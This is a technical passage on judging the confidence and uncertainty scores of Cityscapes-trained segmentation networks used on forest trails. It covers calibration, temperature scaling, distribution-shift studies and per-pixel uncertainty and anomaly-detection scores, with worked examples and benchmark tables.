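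Labelled data is also much scarcer for off-road scenes than for urban ones. *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which combines datasets with different class lists, reports 388,230 urban frames and 18,558 off-road frames in its collection.

For now, a builder who wants to know how well a recent Cityscapes model performs on a particular trail has to test it there. Labelling the test images with three coarse levels takes much less work than finely outlining 30 classes. Humblot-Renaux labelled 55 images this way for one test in the thesis, taking five from each daytime recording so that no single route dominated the score.

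## Reading the model's confidence distribution

Measuring a model's errors requires labelled images from the trail, which most robot builders lack when they start at a new site. The model outputs its confidence with every frame, so a builder can start without labels by comparing the confidence distribution on the trail with the one on city streets. A clear difference suggests that the trail images are unlike the model's training data. Similar distributions are only weak evidence that the predicted labels are correct, because a driving-trained model can mislabel a pixel with high confidence.

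### Building the histogram

The comparison needs trail images and city images that were not used in training. The 500 Cityscapes validation images are the obvious choice for the city images. Training images would exaggerate the difference, because networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on.

The builder runs the model on both sets, with the same resizing and colour processing, and records the confidence at each pixel. It makes sense to leave out void pixels in the city images, since training ignored them. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, but a random sample is enough. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* that their results barely changed beyond 10,000 pixels per image.

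Next, the builder counts how many values fall into each confidence bin and divides by the total, so that sets of different sizes can be compared. Most city pixels usually have a confidence close to 1, so with ten equal bins, nearly all of them would fall in the last one. Narrower bins near 1, or a logarithmic axis for the counts, make the rest of the distribution visible.

Mean confidence is the easiest number to compare, but it can hide a change that affects only part of the image. The low tail, such as the share of pixels with confidence below 0.6, is more sensitive to such a change, but interpreting it requires checking where those pixels lie. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) reports that many errors on Cityscapes run along the edges of objects, where uncertainty is also high. A forest image has many edges between leaves and sky, so its low tail may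 grow even if the model labels the path correctly.

A separate histogram for each predicted class gives more information about the path. If the pixels labelled road form a narrow peak near 1 in the city but a broad hump between 0.5 and 0.8 on the trail, the model is less confident in its road labels on the trail, whether or not those labels are correct. If the peak stays near 1 while the road label extends over the grass, the model is making confident errors that no confidence threshold will catch.

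With even a few labelled trail images, the builder can run a better test by drawing separate histograms for correct and wrong pixels. The cumulative version that Some and Namboodiri plotted shows what share of each group falls on either side of any threshold. They used entropy, which is high when a pixel's probability is spread over many classes, but the same plot works for confidence.

These histograms are useful for comparing one model across places, but much less useful for comparing different models. Some and Namboodiri found that OneFormer, a transformer-based network, gave high entropy over most of a city image, while SegFormer gave low entropy almost everywhere, even though both labelled the images about equally well. A mean confidence of 0.8 could therefore be normal for one network and a warning sign for another.

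### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar images

High confidence does not require strong evidence. Suppose a model with four classes gives one pixel the logits (6, 3, 4, 2) and another the logits (2, −1, 0, −2). The top class leads the others by 3, 2 and 4 in both cases. Because softmax uses only these differences, its probability is the same for both pixels:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-3} + e^{-2} + e^{-4}} = \frac{1}{1.203} \approx 0.83$$

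The raw evidence for the top class is weaker at the second pixel, with a logit of 2 instead of 6. If an unfamiliar surface lowers all the logits by the same amount, the confidence histogram will not change.

The overall level of the logits varies in practice. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, which is 6.19 for the first pixel above and 2.19 for the second. Within a single Cityscapes image, the standard deviation of this number averaged 2.54. The level varies this much on ordinary streets, so a change in it is not necessarily a sign of something strange. Kirscher and colleagues treat the level as arbitrary when correcting probabilities, but some detectors of unknown objects use it as an uncertainty score.

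Training does little to lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar things. The usual loss at a pixel is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct class, so the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. Void pixels don't count towards the loss, so training includes no examples where the right output is low confidence in every class.

Confidence can even rise on unfamiliar images. The last layer of most segmentation networks is linear, so if an unusual texture doubles the features that reach it, the gaps between the logits roughly double. Doubling the logits from (6, 3, 4, 2) to (12, 6, 8, 4) raises the confidence from 0.83 to 0.98.

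### How sky and foliage hide a mislabelled path

Forest images contain a lot of sky and leaves, which look much the same in a city park. A model can be rightly confident about both while it mislabels the path.

In Humblot-Renaux's test on Freiburg Forest, about 65% of the labelled pixels were trees, sky and other obstacles, 26% were grass and 9% were trail. If a model's mean confidence is 0.97 on the obstacles, 0.85 on the grass and 0.90 on the trail, the average for the image is 0.93. If confidence on the trail then drops to 0.50, the average only falls to 0.90, even though the trail is the part of the image that matters most. The low tail of the distribution shows the change much better, because up to 9% of the image has moved into it. Neither the average nor the low tail changes if the model mislabels the trail with a confidence of 0.90.

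Cropping the image to the ground in front of the robot removes most of the sky and some of the foliage. This solves only part of the problem, because confidence also seems less informative on the kinds of ground found on a trail. For each class, Some and Namboodiri calculated how well entropy separates wrong pixels from correct ones. For SegFormer-B5 on Cityscapes, the AUROC was 0.97 for sky and 0.93 for vegetation, but 0.71 for terrain.

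In the same test, a SegFormer-B5 trained on ADE20K, a general dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes, had an AUROC of 0.25 for dirt track and 0.12 for land. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the model was usually more confident on its wrong pixels than on its correct ones. Both classes are probably rare in the test images, so a few scenes may account for these results, and this was not a driving-trained model. The results are still a good reason to check a path's confidence separately from the rest of the frame.

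### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the pixels with a confidence of 0.8 have the right label. If only 60% do, the model is overconfident.

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts $n$ labelled pixels into $m$ bins by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence there:

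$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\,\bigr|$$

Here $|B_i|$ is the number of pixels in bin $i$.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pixels fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, with a mean confidence of 0.85. If 140 of the 200 are correct, the accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.15. The bin holds a fifth of the pixels, so it adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the ECE. If the other 800 pixels have a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.96, they add 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The ECE is 0.046, or 4.6%.

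The gap in the first bin is large, but the fuller bin keeps the total low. Kirscher and colleagues therefore also report the average calibration error, which weights every non-empty bin equally and would be 8.5% in the example. For a single network on Cityscapes, they measured an ECE of 6.3% and an average calibration error of 12.5%.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a bin with a mean confidence of 0.8 holds 100 trail pixels, of which 60 are correct, and 100 foliage pixels, all correct. The whole bin has an accuracy of 80% and a calibration error of zero, yet the model is badly overconfident on the trail. De Jorge and colleagues prove the related result that improving calibration separately on two groups of images can make it worse on the two groups together. For a forest robot, the ECE is worth computing on the ground alone.

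A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify errors. For example, a model that is right on 70% of pixels and has a confidence of 0.70 everywhere is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect pixels.

Calculating ECE requires labels, but a rough accuracy figure is enough for a lower bound, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. Humblot-Renaux's model, for example, has an accuracy of 70% on Freiburg Forest. If its average confidence were 90%, its ECE would be at least 20%.

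### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence. With $T = 2$, the confidence for the logits (6, 3, 4, 2) falls from 0.83 to 0.58. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label does too. The builder chooses the $T$ that minimises the sum of −ln *p* over the pixels of labelled images not used in training, where *p* is again the probability of the correct class.

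This works well on familiar scenes. Kirscher and colleagues fitted $T$ on 50 Cityscapes images for an ensemble of five networks, and the ECE on other Cityscapes images fell from 5.8% to 1.2%. Their results changed little beyond 25 images. A more flexible method that mixes the logits of different classes changed 3.8% of the predicted labels, and about half of those changes turned a correct label into a wrong one.

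A single temperature treats every pixel alike. Local temperature scaling instead trains a small network that takes the image and the logits and produces a temperature $T_v$ for each pixel $v$:

$$p_v = \text{softmax}(z_v / T_v)$$

Letting the temperature vary across the image also leaves the labels unchanged, but it can change which pixels rank as least confident, because the temperature can be high on an unfamiliar patch of ground and low on the sky. A single temperature mostly keeps that ranking, so it does little to help find errors, even where it improves the ECE.

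The original version of the small network takes raw logits as input. Different logits can produce the same probabilities, as in the softmax example, so two pixels with identical probabilities can get different temperatures. Kirscher and colleagues addressed this weakness by using the logarithms of the probabilities as input instead. The ECE on Cityscapes fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

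### From Cityscapes to Indian roads and bad weather

The most thorough test of driving-trained models under distribution shift is the 2023 study by de Jorge and colleagues. They ran Cityscapes-trained networks on two other road datasets without further training. IDD shows roads in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and ACDC shows streets in fog, rain and snow and at night. The main tests scored only the 19 Cityscapes classes, so the results mostly concern familiar things that look unfamiliar.

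The models that were recent at the time were SegFormer, SETR and Segmenter, all transformers, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with some of the same design ideas. The baselines used ResNet, an older convolutional design. An appendix gives exact figures for some of the networks, here in percent:

| Model | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, IDD | mIoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, IDD | ECE, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
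| ResNet-50 (BiT) | 76.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 19.6 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 18.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 20.1 |

Segmenter and the ResNet were equally accurate on Cityscapes, but Segmenter was 16.5 points more accurate in bad weather. It had no similar advantage in calibration. All four networks were well calibrated on Cityscapes and had an ECE of around 20% on ACDC.

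De Jorge and colleagues summarise the change with relative errors, dividing each error by the lowest that any of their models had on Cityscapes. They define mIoU error as 100% minus mIoU. From Cityscapes to ACDC, relative mIoU error rose by a factor of about 2 for the recent models and 3 for the ResNet baselines. Relative calibration error rose by a factor of about 40 for all of them.

The factor of 40 compares each model with the best-calibrated one on Cityscapes, whose ECE must have been around half a percent. The factor is large partly because that starting error was so small. SegFormer-B5's ECE rose 11-fold from its own starting value. The absolute error is more useful for a robot. In bad weather, confidence typically differed from accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

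These were all road scenes, so applying the results to forest trails is an extrapolation. The shift might be worse for the ground than for the trees, and an ECE over the full image would not show the difference.

### City-tuned temperatures on unfamiliar scenes

De Jorge and colleagues fitted a single temperature on held-out Cityscapes images and applied it to IDD and ACDC. Calibration improved somewhat, most for SegFormer, but calibration error on both datasets remained far higher than on Cityscapes.

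For example, suppose the best temperature for city images is 1.2, which lowers the confidence for the logits (6, 3, 4, 2) from 0.83 to 0.77. If pixels with these logits are right only half the time on a trail, the temperature there should be about 2.5, which cannot be estimated from city images.

They also tried dividing the calibration images into 16 groups by appearance, with a separate temperature for each group. This helped when the groups included images from the new setting, but made little difference with city images alone, because none of the groups resembled a snowy night. Randomly changing the colours and brightness of the city images did not reliably help either.

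Local temperature scaling did better on ACDC. Even when trained only on city images, it clearly lowered the error, and for some models it beat a single temperature fitted on ACDC images. It also made confidence much better at separating wrong pixels from correct ones. On Cityscapes, the single temperature was still the best choice.

Later work confirms that city-tuned temperatures help only partly. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that other methods had already adapted from Cityscapes to ACDC using unlabelled images. Its ECE figures are class-balanced, so they are not comparable with the ones above. For DAFormer, a network with the same encoder as SegFormer-B5, the error was 22.8% without correction, 20.2% with a city-tuned temperature and 19.3% with the local version. A network trained with ACDC labels had an error of 12.5%. *DA-Cal*'s method reached 12.2% without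 those labels, but it trains the temperature network during adaptation, so it needs images from the new setting.

In some cases the correction does not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under simulated cloud. A temperature fitted on clear images left the average ECE of one group of models at 40.3%, compared with 40.0% before. By contrast, Kirscher and colleagues found that their gains on Cityscapes persisted when they artificially corrupted the images. But the corrupted images still show the same streets, so this shift is probably milder than a move to another kind of place.

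For a forest robot, it is safest to fit the temperature on labelled trail images. The 25 images that were enough for Kirscher and colleagues came from varied city scenes, so the trail images should also come from different places, days and light conditions. If the labels give only driveability levels, the builder can add up the class probabilities within each level and calibrate those totals.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene by its average confidence

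The average confidence over an image can serve as a simple score for scene-level OOD detection. De Jorge and colleagues tested how well it separates Cityscapes images from those in IDD and ACDC. The AUROC ranged from roughly 0.4 (no better than guessing) to 1.0 (nearly perfect), depending on the model.

The best detector was a small ResNet-18, one of the least accurate networks in the study. Models with a higher mIoU tended to be worse detectors. This may be because a robust network segments snow or an unfamiliar road better, so its confidence falls less and these images are harder to tell apart from familiar ones. Some of that confidence is justified, since the network labels more pixels correctly, but an ECE near 20% on ACDC means much of it is not.

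Replacing an old network with a better one may therefore make the label map more accurate but the confidence scores less useful for warning of unfamiliar images. Local temperature scaling reduced this problem, even when trained only on city images, because it assigned higher temperatures to unfamiliar images, which lowered the network's confidence on them.

De Jorge and colleagues also looked for individual objects outside the class list, such as auto-rickshaws and billboards in IDD. Most models had an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.8. The best was Mask2Former, which predicts a set of regions and classifies each one, instead of classifying every pixel separately. However, it followed the same pattern as the other accurate models at recognising unfamiliar scenes.

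Darkness also weakens the link between confidence and correctness within an image. Some and Namboodiri tested DRN, an older convolutional network trained on Cityscapes, on night images from Zurich. The AUROC for finding wrong pixels by their entropy fell from 0.93 to 0.61. For OneFormer, which is much more accurate at night, it fell to 0.59.

### The BRAVO challenge and newer backbones

A backbone is the part of a network that extracts features from the image. Since 2023, many researchers have replaced ResNet backbones with foundation models, which learn general visual features from very large image collections before training for a specific task. DINOv2, a common choice, learned from unlabelled images. A network with a DINOv2 backbone still counts as driving-trained here if all its labelled training images come from Cityscapes.

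The 2024 BRAVO challenge compared such networks under difficult conditions and drew nearly 100 submissions. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main track allowed only Cityscapes for training. The test images came from ACDC, real scenes with unexpected objects, and Cityscapes images with artificial rain, lens flare, objects or backgrounds.

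*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes a network made by attaching a single linear layer to DINOv2 and training the whole network on Cityscapes. The table compares it with three other networks. The first AUROC measures how well low confidence identifies wrongly labelled pixels, and the second measures how well unknown objects are detected. All figures are percentages.

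| Network | mIoU | ECE | AUROC, wrong pixels | AUROC, unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large), linear layer | 76.7 | 2.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |
| DINOv2 (giant), Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 5.0 | 87.9 | 98.8 |
| DeiT III (small), linear layer | 44.9 | 1.7 | 89.2 | 86.5 |
| SegFormer-B5 baseline | 67.4 | 30.7 | 77.2 | not reported |

An ECE of 2.0% under these conditions is far better than the results from 2023 would suggest. DeiT III learned from the much smaller ImageNet-1K collection and had an even lower ECE, despite labelling the images badly, so DINOv2's pretraining may not explain the result. The two networks share the linear layer and the training procedure, and one of these may be responsible. Kerssies and colleagues applied no calibration method and say the low values need further investigation.

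The decoder also mattered. With Mask2Former's decoder, DINOv2 had the highest mIoU and was the best at finding unknown objects, but its confidence was worse on known classes. Across all submissions, Vu and colleagues found that the score for finding unknown objects had almost no correlation with the combined score for accuracy and confidence on known classes. A second track allowed training on up to seven driving datasets, but its results were no better.

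Kerssies and colleagues also observed that the more accurate networks tended to be worse at detecting their own errors. This may be an effect of the measure used, which depends on how common errors are. When a network makes few errors, a larger share of its low-confidence pixels will be correct.

Later results are mixed. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) describes EoMT, a DINOv2-based network, and tests it on unknown objects from BRAVO. EoMT's area under the precision-recall curve was 89.7%, compared with 56.8% for a Mask2Former with a Swin backbone, a transformer from 2021. This measure rewards a detector for finding the unknown pixels without flagging many others. For classifying whole images, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) finds that models built on foundation models are better calibrated under a shift, and attributes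 this to their pretraining rather than their larger size.

In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) did not find the same advantage for segmentation. They compared ResNet-50, Swin-B and DINOv2, all with a Mask2Former head, on Cityscapes and on VIPER, a set of simulated driving scenes, and no backbone was consistently best. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, both calibration and the detection of badly segmented images became much worse.

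Smith and Ferrie had trouble training DINOv2, which reached only 75.2% mIoU on Cityscapes, compared with 77.4% for ResNet-50, so their result may understate what DINOv2 can do. The choice of head may also matter, since Mask2Former's decoder gave DINOv2 less reliable confidence in BRAVO too. In any case, a builder cannot assume that a foundation model will be well calibrated.

Fog tests from 2026 show that the training images matter as well. For *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich trained DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer on Cityscapes and tested them on the same streets with increasing amounts of artificial fog. SegFormer-B5's ECE rose from 2.7% in clear air to 8.5% in the densest fog. The mIoU of the smallest SegFormer, B0, dropped from 65.8% to 47.0%, but its confidence fell by roughly as much as its accuracy, so its ECE ended at 3.6%,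 almost the same as in clear air.

Landgraf and Ulrich then repeated the training with CutMix, which pastes a random rectangle from one training image into another, together with its labels. In the densest fog, this lowered the ECE of all six networks they tested (from 8.5% to 6.2% for SegFormer-B5), while mIoU changed little for most of them. CutMix needs no forest images and adds no computation while the robot is running, but a published model would have to be retrained to benefit from it. Whether the benefit carries over from foggy streets to a forest trail is untested.

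## Computing an uncertainty score

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, but it ignores most of what a network computes for a pixel. Other scores use all the class probabilities, the raw logits, the outputs of several networks, or the features inside one network. They differ in what a robot builder needs besides a published model and in how many times a network must run on each camera frame.

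| Score | Needed besides a published model | Runs per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, entropy, maximum logit, energy | nothing | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | dropout layers in the network | often 10 |
| Ensemble | several separately trained networks | 1 per network, often 4 or 5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, distance to prototypes | labelled training images | 1 |
| Evidential learning | retraining with a new output layer and loss | 1 |

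In all the formulas below, a higher score means more uncertainty.

### Scores from a single output

The maximum softmax score is one minus the confidence:

$$u = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. Similar classes split the probability between them, as Zhao, Li and Guo (2025) point out in *From Pixel to Mask*, a survey of methods for finding unknown objects. If road, sidewalk and terrain tie for the highest logit on a patch of bare soil, the confidence there can't exceed one third, although all three classes describe ground.

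Entropy takes every class into account:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all $K$ classes are equally probable, which is 2.94 for the 19 Cityscapes classes. Suppose two pixels both have a maximum softmax score of 0.5. If the other half of the probability goes to a single class, the entropy is 0.69. If it is spread evenly over the other 18, the entropy is 2.14. Entropy therefore distinguishes a pixel split between two classes from one with no clear second candidate, while the maximum softmax score does not.

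Entropy misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. In *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation* (2023), Gummadi, Kent and colleagues found that a Cityscapes network gave mostly low entropy even on unknown objects. They fine-tuned it to give higher entropy on blurred objects, then trained a small second network to find errors from the entropy map and the predicted labels. The labels matter because high entropy is normal where grass meets a bush, but not where grass meets a building. The system ran at 30 to 40 frames per second. However, the second network learned which patterns are normal on city streets, whereas most boundaries on a trail are between similar-looking plants.

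The maximum logit and energy scores skip the softmax:

$$u_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k z_k, \qquad E = -T \ln \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $T$ is a temperature, often set to 1. Unlike softmax scores, both depend on the overall level of the logits. For example, two pixels with the logits (6, 3, 4, 2) and (2, −1, 0, −2) have the same confidence and entropy. But their maximum logit scores are −6 and −2 and their energies are −6.19 and −2.19, so the second pixel is more uncertain by both scores.

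At $T = 1$, the energy equals the maximum logit score plus the logarithm of the confidence. If road and terrain both have a logit of 5 and all other logits are far lower, the energy is −5.69, compared with about −5 if only one logit were 5. Energy therefore rates the tied pixel as less uncertain, even though its confidence is only about 0.5. This is reasonable for detecting unknown objects, because the pixel does look like ground, but it is a drawback for detecting wrong labels.

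Logits also run higher for some classes than for others. Standardized max logit corrects for this with the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the largest logit among training pixels that the network assigns to class $c$:

$$u = -\frac{\max_k z_k - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Suppose the largest logit averages 12 for road and 7 for terrain, both with a standard deviation of 2. A logit of 7 is then average for terrain but 2.5 standard deviations below average for road. The full method also smooths the score and suppresses it along class boundaries. Unlike the other scores in this group, this one requires a pass over the training images.

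### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero during training so the network does not depend on any one of them. Software normally switches it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network several times on the same image, zeroing different features each time. An ensemble instead consists of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights.

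In both cases, the builder averages the probabilities from $M$ runs and computes the entropy of the average:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

*Better than Average* (2026) uses 10 dropout runs or 5 ensemble members. It also tests a third option, test-time augmentation, which runs one network on 16 altered versions of the image and then reverses the alterations.

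The main drawback of Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles is the time they take. If a network handles 20 frames per second, ten runs in sequence cut this to two, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres between results. Monte Carlo dropout can be faster if the dropout layers are near the output, because the layers before them only have to run once. Every member of an ensemble has to run in full, and each also needs its own training and memory.

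Ensembles can be worth the extra resources they need. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compared the methods on MUAD, a dataset of driving scenes, using a simple segmentation network. Ensembles of four networks did best on most measures, ahead of Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs. Packed ensembles, which fit several smaller networks into one, used a quarter of the parameters.

Smith and Ferrie found less consistent gains. They compared 39 ways of combining dropout, test-time augmentation and earlier video frames with a single run of the same Mask2Former network. Repeated runs often improved the detection of images with unknown objects by more than 10%, but no combination of dataset and backbone gave a dependable gain across tasks.

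Using earlier frames worked especially well for unknown objects, partly because the objects in the test appeared only in the latest frame and so stood out against the earlier ones. A log lying across a trail, however, would be visible in the earlier frames too. Smith and Ferrie suggest first deploying a single-run score where errors are not critical, and they agree with earlier work that test-time augmentation is a simple and effective next step.

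### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, for example from motion blur or a pixel that covers both grass and soil, and more data doesn't remove it. A driving-trained model has epistemic uncertainty about leaf litter, and reducing it requires training images that show leaf litter, since more city images would do little.

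Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, describe the standard way to separate the two. The entropy of the averaged prediction, known as predictive entropy, is the total. The average entropy of the individual members estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference, the mutual information, estimates the epistemic part:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

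Suppose there are two classes, trail and grass, and two ensemble members. One predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Each member is quite confident but they disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the class.

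Now suppose both members predict (0.5, 0.5). The predictive entropy is again 0.69, but so is each member's own entropy, so the mutual information is 0. This result is expected at a blurred trail edge where either label would be defensible. Because predictive entropy is the same in both cases, Shoeb and colleagues consider it reliable for finding unknown objects only when the familiar images contain nothing ambiguous, but forest images contain many ambiguous pixels.

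Mutual information fails in a third case, when the ensemble members all make the same mistake. If both members predict (0.9, 0.1), mutual information is 0 whether they are right or wrong. Networks trained on the same city streets may well make the same mistake on a trail.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Shoeb and colleagues note that the two estimates are often strongly correlated. *Fishyscapes*, by Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, describes an earlier argument that the division only makes sense for inputs resembling the training data, and that unfamiliar inputs need a third category, distributional uncertainty. For a forest robot, high mutual information is a useful warning, but low mutual information is weak evidence that the terrain is familiar to the model.

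### Distance in feature space

Instead of examining the output, a system can check whether a pixel's features resemble those from training. The Mahalanobis method runs the trained network over its training images and fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. For a new pixel with features $h$, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$u = \min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

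Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$ and $\Sigma_c$ is its covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Some versions use one covariance matrix for all classes.

The matrix matters because some features vary more than others. Suppose a class has two uncorrelated features with a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3. Pixels at (3, 0) and (0, 3) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9 and 1, so only the first is unusual for the class.

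The method needs one run of the network per frame and leaves its weights unchanged. With 256 features and 19 classes, the matrices hold about 1.2 million numbers, which take up little memory on a modern robot computer. The builder needs the labelled training images, which are available for Cityscapes but may not be for a vendor's closed model.

A single Gaussian fits a class badly if its members look very different. Prototype methods instead store many typical examples of each class. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe a leading method of this type, PixOOD, which works as follows:

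1. A DINOv2 backbone, whose weights stay fixed, turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into a list of features.
2. For each class, a small network computes a logit, and the system measures the distance from the patch to the nearest of 1,000 prototypes.
3. The system calculates how much better these two numbers fit the training patches of that class than a reference distribution for unknown things. This is the likelihood ratio $r_c$.
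4. It looks up $F_c(r_c)$, the share of the class's training patches whose ratio is no higher.

The final score is

$$u = 1 - \max_c F_c(r_c)$$

A patch gets an uncertainty score of 0.97 if it fits the terrain class better than only 3% of the terrain patches in training do, and fits every other class even less well.

PixOOD's original code, with a small DINOv2 backbone, processed about four frames per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer often built into robots. De Martino and colleagues raised the speed to 75 frames per second, at 0.44 joules per frame, by moving the scoring from the processor to the graphics chip and compiling the network for that chip. PixOOD can therefore run in real time, but the robot has to run it as a second network unless its segmentation model shares PixOOD's backbone.

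Both methods depend on the network's features preserving the differences that matter on a trail. Training on Cityscapes teaches the network to separate 19 classes, one of which, terrain, includes soil, sand and grass. The loss does not directly train the network to distinguish firm soil from mud, or either from leaf litter. The network may therefore give all three almost the same features, close to those of the terrain examples from training. The distance would then be small and the uncertainty score low, even on mud that could trap the robot.

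No formula can distinguish two surfaces from their features if those features are identical. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a related problem in image classification, where scores based only on feature geometry missed anomalies that stayed close to the familiar features, and proposes adding the energy score. But energy can't separate two surfaces whose features are identical when they enter the last layer, because it is calculated from the logits, which that layer computes from those features. Features from a more broadly trained backbone such as DINOv2 are more likely to differ between the two surfaces.

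The opposite failure is also possible, since Blum and colleagues found that changes in visual appearance can mislead feature-based methods. If the light under trees moves every pixel's features away from those of the city examples, the whole frame gets a high score, including trees that the model labels correctly. The score then indicates that the scene is unfamiliar, but not which labels are wrong.

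Detectors may miss smaller changes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested them on images whose appearance had shifted, and they improved only when the shift was large. A gradual change from a city park to woodland may therefore be harder to detect than a sudden one.

### Evidential learning

Evidential learning changes the output layer so that the network can express a lack of evidence. Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a function that turns negative outputs into zero. The result for each class, $e_k$, counts as evidence for it. With $K$ classes, the probabilities and the uncertainty are

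$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The values $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. It becomes narrower as the evidence increases.

With 19 classes and no evidence, $S$ is 19, every class has a probability of 1/19, and the uncertainty is 1. If road has 171 units of evidence and the other classes have none, $S$ is 190, the probability of road is 0.91 and the uncertainty is 0.1. If road and terrain share those 171 units equally, each has a probability of 0.46, but the uncertainty is still 0.1. The score therefore distinguishes a pixel with conflicting evidence from one with no evidence in a single run.

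The builder has to retrain the network, and the usual squared-error loss encourages overconfidence by pushing the network towards giving one class all the probability. Brosch and colleagues mainly minimise one minus the probability of the correct class, which they derive from the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions. They keep a smaller share of the squared-error loss to stabilise training, and also test terms that penalise excess evidence and favour similar outputs for neighbouring pixels.

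None of this guarantees low evidence on a trail. The network learns from city images how much evidence to assign, so a trail surface whose features resemble those of asphalt will still produce evidence for road.

### What the road-anomaly benchmarks measure

Most published comparisons of these scores use benchmarks for unknown objects in street scenes. Blum and colleagues released one such benchmark, Fishyscapes, in 2019. One part contains Cityscapes images with animals, furniture and other objects pasted in. Another contains real photographs from Lost and Found, a dataset recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

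*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) added two sets of real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web, with unknown objects anywhere in the frame. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of obstacles such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, and its evaluation covers only pixels on the road.

The benchmarks score a detector by average precision and FPR95. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, with pixels on unknown objects as the positive cases. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of unknown pixels. FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

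The table gives average precision in percent. The guessing row follows from the pixel counts in Chan and colleagues, who also report the Mahalanobis results. The PixOOD figures come from Shoeb and colleagues and from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). The remaining figures come from Brosch and colleagues.

| Score | LostAndFound | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14 |
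| Ensemble | 2.9 | 1.1 | 17.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.8 | 4.9 | 28.9 |
| Maximum softmax | 30.1 | 15.7 | 28.0 |
| Entropy | 47.1 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
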